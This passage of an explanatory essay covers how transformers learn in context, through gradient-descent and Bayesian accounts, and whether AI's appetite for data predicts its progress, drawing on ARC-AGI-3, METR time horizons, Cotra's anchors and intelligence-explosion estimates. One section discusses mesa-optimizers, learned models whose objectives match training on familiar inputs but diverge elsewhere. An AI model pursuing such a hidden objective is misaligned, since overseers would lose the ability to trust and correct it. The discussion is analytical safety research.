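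GPT-3 differs from RL² mainly in that nobody designed its tasks. Duan and colleagues chose a family of slot machines and drew tasks from it, while GPT-3's task distribution was only "implicit in the pre-training data". A vocabulary list or a page of solved sums works as a small practice task, because the earlier lines help predict the later ones. The outer loop trained the network only to predict text better, and few-shot learning developed as a by-product.

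On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 answered 64.3% of questions correctly with instructions alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with more examples. The examples were other questions with their answers, so they could hardly have taught the model the missing facts. They probably showed it what kind of answer to give. Across many tests, larger models gained more from examples than smaller ones.

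Brown and colleagues did not know whether GPT-3 learns new tasks from its prompt or only recognizes tasks from pretraining. They thought it depended on the task, since GPT-3 must have learned to translate during pretraining but probably learned from the prompt how to use a made-up word. The question is still unsettled. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) write in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* that without precise definitions and measures, it is hard to say how far the abilities of large models amount to genuine meta-learning.

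### What the fixed network computes

One way around this problem is to give a transformer tasks that it could not have seen before. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on linear functions, each of which multiplies 20 input numbers by 20 hidden coefficients and adds up the results. Every prompt contained examples of one random function, and the network had to predict the output for the next input. Least squares recovers such a function exactly from 20 examples. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of about 1.

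The fixed weights must encode some way of working out a function from examples, because memorization can't explain this. Training covered 32 million functions, but even the closest of them to a test function would give an error of about 0.2.

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proposed a specific one. Take a linear model $y = Wx$ and $N$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$. One step of gradient descent on the squared error, with step size $\eta$, changes the weights by

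$$\Delta W = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Wx_i - y_i)\,x_i^\top.$$

If $W$ starts at zero, the prediction for a new input $x$ after that step is

$$\hat{y} = \Delta W x = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i^\top x).$$

The right-hand side compares the new input with each example by multiplying their numbers pairwise and summing the products. It then adds up the labels, scaling each by how closely its example matches the input. A simplified attention layer does this computation, so it can make the same prediction as a model that has taken a gradient step, even though its own weights have not changed.

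For example, suppose the inputs are single numbers and the examples are $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$, which fit $y = 2x$. For the input 3, the formula gives $\tfrac{\eta}{2}(2\cdot 3 + 4\cdot 6) = 15\eta$, which equals the right answer, 6, when the step size $\eta$ is 0.4. No single step size suits every set of examples, so the outer loop has to find one that works well on average over the task distribution.

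The construction shows only that an attention layer *can* do this. But when von Oswald and colleagues trained such a layer on random regression tasks, its predictions matched those of one gradient step almost perfectly. Stacked layers took several steps and improved on plain gradient descent. In parallel work, Ekin Akyürek and colleagues found a more complicated construction that needs a chain of layers for one step, and showed that trained transformers perform like models fitted by gradient descent.

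These attention layers lacked the softmax that real transformers use, and the tasks were regression, whereas a language model chooses among words. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, removed both simplifications, though still with a single layer and artificial data. They found that the trained layer behaves like one step of gradient descent on a transformed version of the inputs, with a step size that depends on how many examples lie near the query. Its prediction is

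$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(c\sum_{i} a_i\, y_i\right), \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{s\,x_i^\top x}}{\sum_j e^{s\,x_j^\top x}},$$

where training sets the constants $c$ and $s$. The sum inside the brackets is essentially the weighted vote of a matching network. The same computation is thus a gradient step under one description and a comparison with stored examples under another, which makes it less surprising that a transformer can "do gradient descent".

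### Real language models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, doubted that any of this describes real language models, which train on ordinary text rather than on sequences of inputs and outputs from one family of functions. At the size of LLaMa-7B, a language model from Meta, the construction would also need more than 99.99% of the entries in two of its weight matrices to be zero, far more than in the real model.

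They also tested whether the order of the examples matters. Gradient descent that averages over all the examples gives the same result in any order. When they gave LLaMa-7B eight examples in ten different orders, its output varied with the order, and by a different amount than under gradient descent or two common variants. This is good evidence against an exact equivalence, but something similar to gradient descent could still play a part. Von Oswald and colleagues had expected their account to explain only a limited part of a complex process, and Shen and colleagues called the equivalence an open hypothesis.

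A result from 2025 applies to a more realistic design but establishes less than it may seem to. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, showed that the effect of a prompt is mathematically equal to a small change in the weights. Let $a$ be the output of an attention layer for the query alone, $a'$ its output when the prompt is present, and $W$ the weights of the next layer. Then the change

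$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a'-a)\,a^\top}{\lVert a\rVert^2}$$

has the same effect as the prompt, because $(W+\Delta W)a = Wa + W(a'-a) = Wa'$. The equation holds for any prompt and any weights, even those of an untrained network that can't learn anything. The change also depends on the query, so it isn't one updated model that has learned the task. Dherin and colleagues make clear that the network never computes this change, and that any series of additive updates can be written as gradient descent on a suitably chosen error.

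The main rival account describes in-context learning as Bayesian inference, which means weighing possible explanations by how well they fit the evidence. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), Sang Michael Xie and colleagues supposed that every document in pretraining has a hidden concept, such as a topic and format, that shapes its text. A model that predicts the text well has to infer the concept $c$, and it can do the same with the examples in a prompt:

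$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_c p(y \mid c, \text{prompt})\;p(c \mid \text{prompt}).$$

On this account, the prompt mostly helps the model find the right concept among those it acquired in pretraining.

The two accounts can both be true, because Bayesian inference specifies which predictions are best given a task distribution, and gradient descent is one procedure that might approximate them. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) explains that a meta-learned network approximates the best possible Bayesian learner if it is expressive enough and the outer loop finds the best weights. The outer loop can fail to find them, as it did for RL² on 50-armed bandit problems.

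*Meta-in-context learning in large language models* (2023) reports that GPT-3 matched or slightly beat Bayesian linear regression on small regression problems. Many sensible methods would make similar predictions on such problems, so this result is weak evidence about the mechanism. Within a prompt containing several tasks, GPT-3 did better on the last than on the first. Its expectations had apparently moved towards the kind of function it was seeing, so the prompt also served as a small outer loop.

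### How many training tasks it takes

Whether a network learns new tasks or only recognizes old ones depends heavily on how many tasks it trains on. The LSTM of 2001 only recognized old tasks when it trained on Boolean functions, but it did something more general when it trained on quadratic functions.

Louis Kirsch and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on tasks made from one collection of handwritten digits by randomly transforming the images and shuffling the labels, which let them create many tasks. Networks trained on few tasks memorized them, but large enough networks trained on enough tasks learned a procedure that also worked on unfamiliar collections of images.

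Allan Raventós and colleagues (2023) found a similar threshold for linear functions. Below it, the transformer behaved like a Bayesian learner that considers only the functions from its training set. Above it, the transformer also did well on new functions, and its predictions approached those of a standard regression method that assumes any linear function is possible. A strict Bayesian account does not easily explain this, because the training set was still finite, and the best strategy for that set would have been to keep considering only the functions in it. The transformer generalized better because it did not find that strategy.

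The number of tasks needed varies a lot with the problem. Garg and colleagues needed only 10,000 distinct functions to get a similarly low error on new ones. AdA did better with a pool of 25 billion tasks than with one of 200 million, particularly when its network was larger.

In *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification*, Magen and Vardi (2025) proved how much diverse training tasks can help in a simple case. Each input has $d$ numbers, but the differences that matter for classification lie in the same $k$ directions in every task. A learner trained only on the new task needs a number of examples proportional to $d$. A simplified transformer already trained on enough related tasks needs a number roughly proportional to $k$, almost as few as if it had been given the directions. If $d$ is 1,000 and $k$ is 10, the transformer needs about a hundredth as many examples,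 ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For a given signal-to-noise ratio, the number of training tasks sufficient for this result also grows with $k$, not $d$.

### Models that learn in their weights while in use

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls in-context learning a static form of meta-learning, because the examples in the prompt don't change the weights. The model loses what it learned when the prompt is gone, and full attention takes more computation as the prompt gets longer. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), by Arnuv Tandon and colleagues, the model instead updates some of its weights as it reads a long text. It takes gradient steps on predicting the text's next words, which compresses the text into those weights. As in MAML, the outer loop prepares the initialization for these updates. With 3 billion parameters, the model used longer texts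 about as well as a transformer with full attention, and its computation per word did not grow with the length of the text. Full attention remained much better at retrieving a specific detail from far back, as one would expect if compression discards details.

### Learners with objectives of their own

Training that can produce a learner nobody designed might also produce one that pursues the wrong objective. Evan Hubinger and colleagues raised this concern in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They called a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective a *mesa-optimizer*, from a Greek word for "within", as a counterpart to "meta". Meta-learning researchers create a learner inside the network deliberately, but Hubinger and colleagues worried that ordinary training could create an optimizer unintentionally, with an objective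 that matches the training objective on familiar inputs and differs from it elsewhere. Von Oswald and colleagues applied the term to their transformers, and *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) uses it for the inner loop generally, noting that the inner algorithm can have a different update procedure and different biases from the outer one. But fast adaptation alone doesn't show that a model has its own objective in the worrying sense. The attention layer above reduces its error on the examples in the prompt, and nothing in its formula refers to any outcome beyond the next prediction. An agent like AdA is closer to the concern because it explores and acts to gain reward. Even there, the strongest evidence would be an agent that skilfully pursued something other than what its training had rewarded when its environment changed.

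## Does AI's need for so much data tell us how fast it will progress?

Duan and colleagues motivated RL² by pointing out that the best Atari-playing program of the time needed nearly 40 days of nonstop play to master a game, while a human player needed 2 hours. They attributed most of this roughly 480-fold gap to the program's lack of a good prior, since it began each game with no information about the world.

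A system can also close the gap without a better prior. In 2021 Weirui Ye and colleagues published EfficientZero, which also starts each game from scratch but learns to predict the results of its actions and uses those predictions to plan ahead. After two hours of play per game, its median score across 26 Atari games was 109% of the human score. It learned more from each minute of play partly by doing more computation for that minute.

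*Sample efficiency* (how little data a learner needs to reach a given skill) therefore differs from *compute efficiency* (how little computation it needs). Most estimates of algorithmic progress, including those discussed in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, concern compute efficiency. The length of task an AI can complete is a third quantity, which describes what the finished system can do, regardless of how much data or computation its training used.

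In language, the first two give very different gaps between people and machines. A child hears at most about 100 million words by age 13, according to the organizers of BabyLM, a contest to train language models on that much text. Meta's Llama 3.1 (2024) trained on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), over 100,000 times as much. But if the brain performs $10^{15}$ operations per second, a central estimate from Joseph Carlsmith (2020), it performs about $4\times10^{23}$ in thirteen years. Llama's training took $3.8\times10^{25}$, only about 100 times as many. Carlsmith considered anything from $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ operations per second plausible, so the computation gap could be anywhere from none to 10,000-fold. Anywhere in that range, the child's brain does more computation per word than Llama's training did, though much of it is for seeing and moving.

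Developers also use more data than they have to. For any training budget, some combination of model size and data gives the best model. According to *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), frontier models are trained on up to 100 times more data than that combination requires, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Developers therefore use part of the data for economic reasons, and that part is little evidence of what the same algorithms could do with less.

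### A missing ingredient

Some researchers think the gap shows that current AI lacks something essential, so that progress will stall or need new ideas. François Chollet laid the groundwork in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy skill with enough training data. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Leaving out some weights, his measure is the average over many tasks of

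$$\frac{\text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}.$$

Generalization difficulty is how much the test situations differ from those the system has prepared for. Two equally skilled systems can score very differently if one needed far more practice.

In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applied a similar idea to jobs. He argued that people are useful at work largely because they build up context and learn from their mistakes, which language models don't do. He compared using one to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and writing better instructions for the next. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn white-collar work on the job as easily as a person does. On Patel's podcast that November, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that models generalize dramatically worse than people. He pointed out that a teenager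 learns to drive in about ten hours, and he expected a system that learns like a human in 5 to 20 years.

Patel has since changed his forecast. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI that is at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. His main reason is how quickly AI has solved well-defined mathematical problems. He argues that AI research suits the same abilities because companies want training recipes that work and can test them without much new theory. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still says that the lack of basic learning abilities limits how productive models are. But he now thinks AI can speed up its own development without first acquiring those abilities, so their absence need not mean slow progress.

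Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, still holds a strong version of the missing-ingredient view. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he considers language models roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed have founded a company to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. A known obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material destroys older skills, but Sutton thinks it can be solved.

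The benchmark ARC-AGI-3, from the foundation Chollet co-founded, measures something close to what he defined. An agent enters an unfamiliar game with no instructions or stated goal and has to work out the rules by acting. The score compares how many actions the agent takes on each level with a baseline from people seeing the game for the first time (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The best verified score rose from 0.51% in March 2026 to 7.78% in July. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between moves. It took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% with the same kind of setup.

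Much of the improvement came from better memory within a game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes GPT-5.6's earlier gain to keeping its past reasoning and compressing long histories. Zeng and colleagues went further and had models write each game's rules as a program, test it against what happened and use it to plan. This raised GPT-5.6's score on the public games from 13% to 95% without changing its weights. The model could evidently learn the games quickly, but the standard setup kept it from remembering enough of what it had seen.

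So on small turn-based games, AI now learns from less experience than most people need. This is strong evidence against the claim that language models can't pick up anything new efficiently. It is weaker evidence of intelligence in Chollet's sense, because the score counts only actions in the game, not the enormous experience that went into pretraining. The games also don't test whether a model retains what it learned and builds on it for months, which was Patel's concern.

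Progress on longer tasks has also continued. The evaluation group METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this doubles about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They are weaker on work that requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These results don't measure sample efficiency, since a model may handle a 27-hour task because it was trained on a huge number of similar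 ones.

### Evolution as the outer loop

Comparing 40 days with 2 hours is perhaps unfair, because evolution had shaped the human player's brain over hundreds of millions of years. If evolution was the outer loop, pretraining should be compared with evolution, and in-context learning with what a person learns in a lifetime. ARC-AGI-3 is a fairer comparison because the model and the person both start with extensive preparation.

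One objection is that the genome is too small to hold much learned content. It has about 3 billion base pairs, or roughly 750 megabytes at two bits each, while the brain has on the order of 100 trillion connections, so the genome can't list their strengths. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who called this the "genomic bottleneck" in 2019, thought that evolution encodes innate abilities in the genome as compact rules for wiring the brain.

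A learning algorithm would also fit easily in the genome. The learned optimizer of Andrychowicz and colleagues had only a few thousand weights, and it trained networks many times larger. But this reply weakens the original argument. If evolution mainly supplied a learning algorithm, its role resembles that of the engineers who design networks and optimizers, and childhood resembles pretraining. The right comparison for a model's training data is then the child's 100 million words, and the gap is still large.

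In the same interview, Sutskever said that evolution may have prepared people for seeing and moving, but that mathematics and programming are too recent for that, and people still learn them from relatively little data. He took this as a sign that people have a better learning algorithm. The argument is good but not decisive, because new skills can reuse old abilities. A programmer relies on language and on reasoning about objects and causes, much as MAML's networks solved new image tasks largely with features they already had.

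#### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, turned such comparisons into a forecast in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020). TAI, or transformative AI, means AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Her lowest estimate of the computation needed to train it started from one human lifetime, about $10^{24}$ operations. Her highest covered all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, about $10^{41}$. Training Llama 3.1 took about 40 times the first figure and less than a thousand-trillionth of the second, so whether machines look wasteful or efficient depends almost entirely on whether one compares them with a human lifetime or with evolution.

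Cotra put most of her weight between these extremes, on neural networks that do about as much computation per second as a brain. For those, she estimated training computation as

$$C = F \times H \times D, \qquad D = K P^{0.8}.$$

$F$ is the number of operations the model performs per second of its experience, and $D$ is the number of training examples, which grows with the number of parameters $P$ ($K$ is a constant). $H$ is the *effective horizon length*, the average amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change made the model better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost every second, while one that learns to run a company from its quarterly results would wait three months for each example.

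In the report's central case, $F$ is about $10^{16}$ and $P$ about $3\times10^{14}$, which implies a few hundred trillion examples. Taking $D = 3\times10^{14}$, a one-second horizon requires

$$10^{16} \times 1 \times 3\times10^{14} = 3\times10^{30}$$

operations. A horizon of a million seconds, about 12 days, requires a million times as many, $3\times10^{36}$. Cotra considered horizons from one second up to a billion seconds, or about 32 years, so this one uncertain quantity could move the cost by nine orders of magnitude.

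Meta-learning could make the horizon long, because the outer loop can test whether a change has made a system a better *learner* only after the system has learned something, which might take hours or days. In evolution, each such test took a generation. In 2022 Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that training for meta-learning might be unnecessary and short horizons might be enough.

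Cotra has also judged her more recent forecasts too cautious. In January 2026 she expected METR's time horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, after Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, she guessed that it would pass 100 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra, 2026). In November METR measured 27 hours, which is much closer to her January forecast, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

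METR's time horizon measures how long a task takes a person, while Cotra's effective horizon length measures how long training must wait for useful feedback. If competence at 27-hour tasks had required a 27-hour training horizon, Cotra's formula would give about $3\times10^{35}$ operations to train a brain-sized model. Yet Kaplan (2026) reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$. The LessWrong user backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that this total includes reinforcement learning, the stage where long horizons would require the most computation.

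Part of the difference comes from better algorithms, since Cotra's figures assumed 2020 algorithms, and part comes from the models being much smaller than her brain-sized ones. These models also have not yet transformed the world in her sense. Still, the evidence clearly favours short horizons, because models learn to do day-long tasks without needing anything close to a day of experience per training example.

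### Headroom for better algorithms

The same gap can also be a reason to expect fast progress. If a brain learns from so little data, better learning algorithms must be possible, and AI that does AI research might find them quickly.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research organization Forethought estimated how much AI progress could speed up if AI fully automated AI research and the amount of hardware stayed fixed. They gave about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in under a year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would.

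The estimate depends heavily on $r$, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. On fixed hardware, doubling efficiency also doubles the research that AI can do, so each new doubling takes $2^{1/r-1}$ times as long as the one before. If $r$ is 1.2, close to their central guess, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last, and progress accelerates until it approaches some limit. If $r$ is 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer and progress slows down. Their range for $r$, 0.4 to 3.6, includes both outcomes, and they described their inputs as very uncertain.

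They also had to guess how far away the limit is, and put it roughly 6 to 16 factors of ten beyond the first AI that could automate the research. Comparison with the brain supports only part of that. Cotra estimates that a lifetime of learning takes about $10^{24}$ operations, about two factors of ten below the $10^{26}$ that Kaplan gives as a ceiling for most recent Claude models. The true gap may be larger, since those models don't yet match people at everything. Even so, most of the assumed room for improvement would have to come from algorithms that use computation more efficiently than the brain does. The much larger gap in data can't simply be added to the gap in computation, because an algorithm that needs less data may need more computation, as EfficientZero illustrates.

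Kaplan also writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. This supports the idea that software can improve quickly, but it concerns compute efficiency, and a good part of the improvement may have come from choosing better data. At small scale, Patel and Han found that better data cut the computation needed for a given score 12-fold between 2019 and 2025, while better models cut it 3.7-fold. They caution that data quality may matter less for large models. Selecting good pages from a much larger collection reduces the computation needed for training, but it doesn't make the model learn more like a child.

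Estimates of the overall rate vary widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls 16- to 60-fold a year, compared with about 3-fold in an earlier estimate it cites. The earlier estimate covered pretraining up to 2023, while MIRI's covers 2023 to 2025 and includes later stages of training.

Past algorithmic gains may also overstate what research could achieve on fixed hardware, because some algorithms help mostly at large scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites experiments in which the transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at $10^{15}$ operations and 28 times as efficient at $10^{17}$. Much of that advantage would never have appeared if computation had not grown. Davidson (2026) accepts in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against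 a software intelligence explosion?* that this weakens the case for such an explosion. He thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, which is too short a time for growth in computation to distort the result much. He illustrates this with invented numbers and asks companies to publish the real ones.

Direct evidence suggests that AI progress is accelerating sharply, but that evidence is hard to check. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found capabilities at Anthropic advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own work and saw no bottleneck that would stop it. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)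 discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Faster research makes it more likely that a better learning algorithm will be found soon, but the acceleration so far need not have come from models that learn from less data.

Patel and Cotra revised their forecasts in 2026, Patel mainly because of results in mathematics and Cotra mainly because of results on long software tasks. Models could also have improved at both without needing less data to learn.
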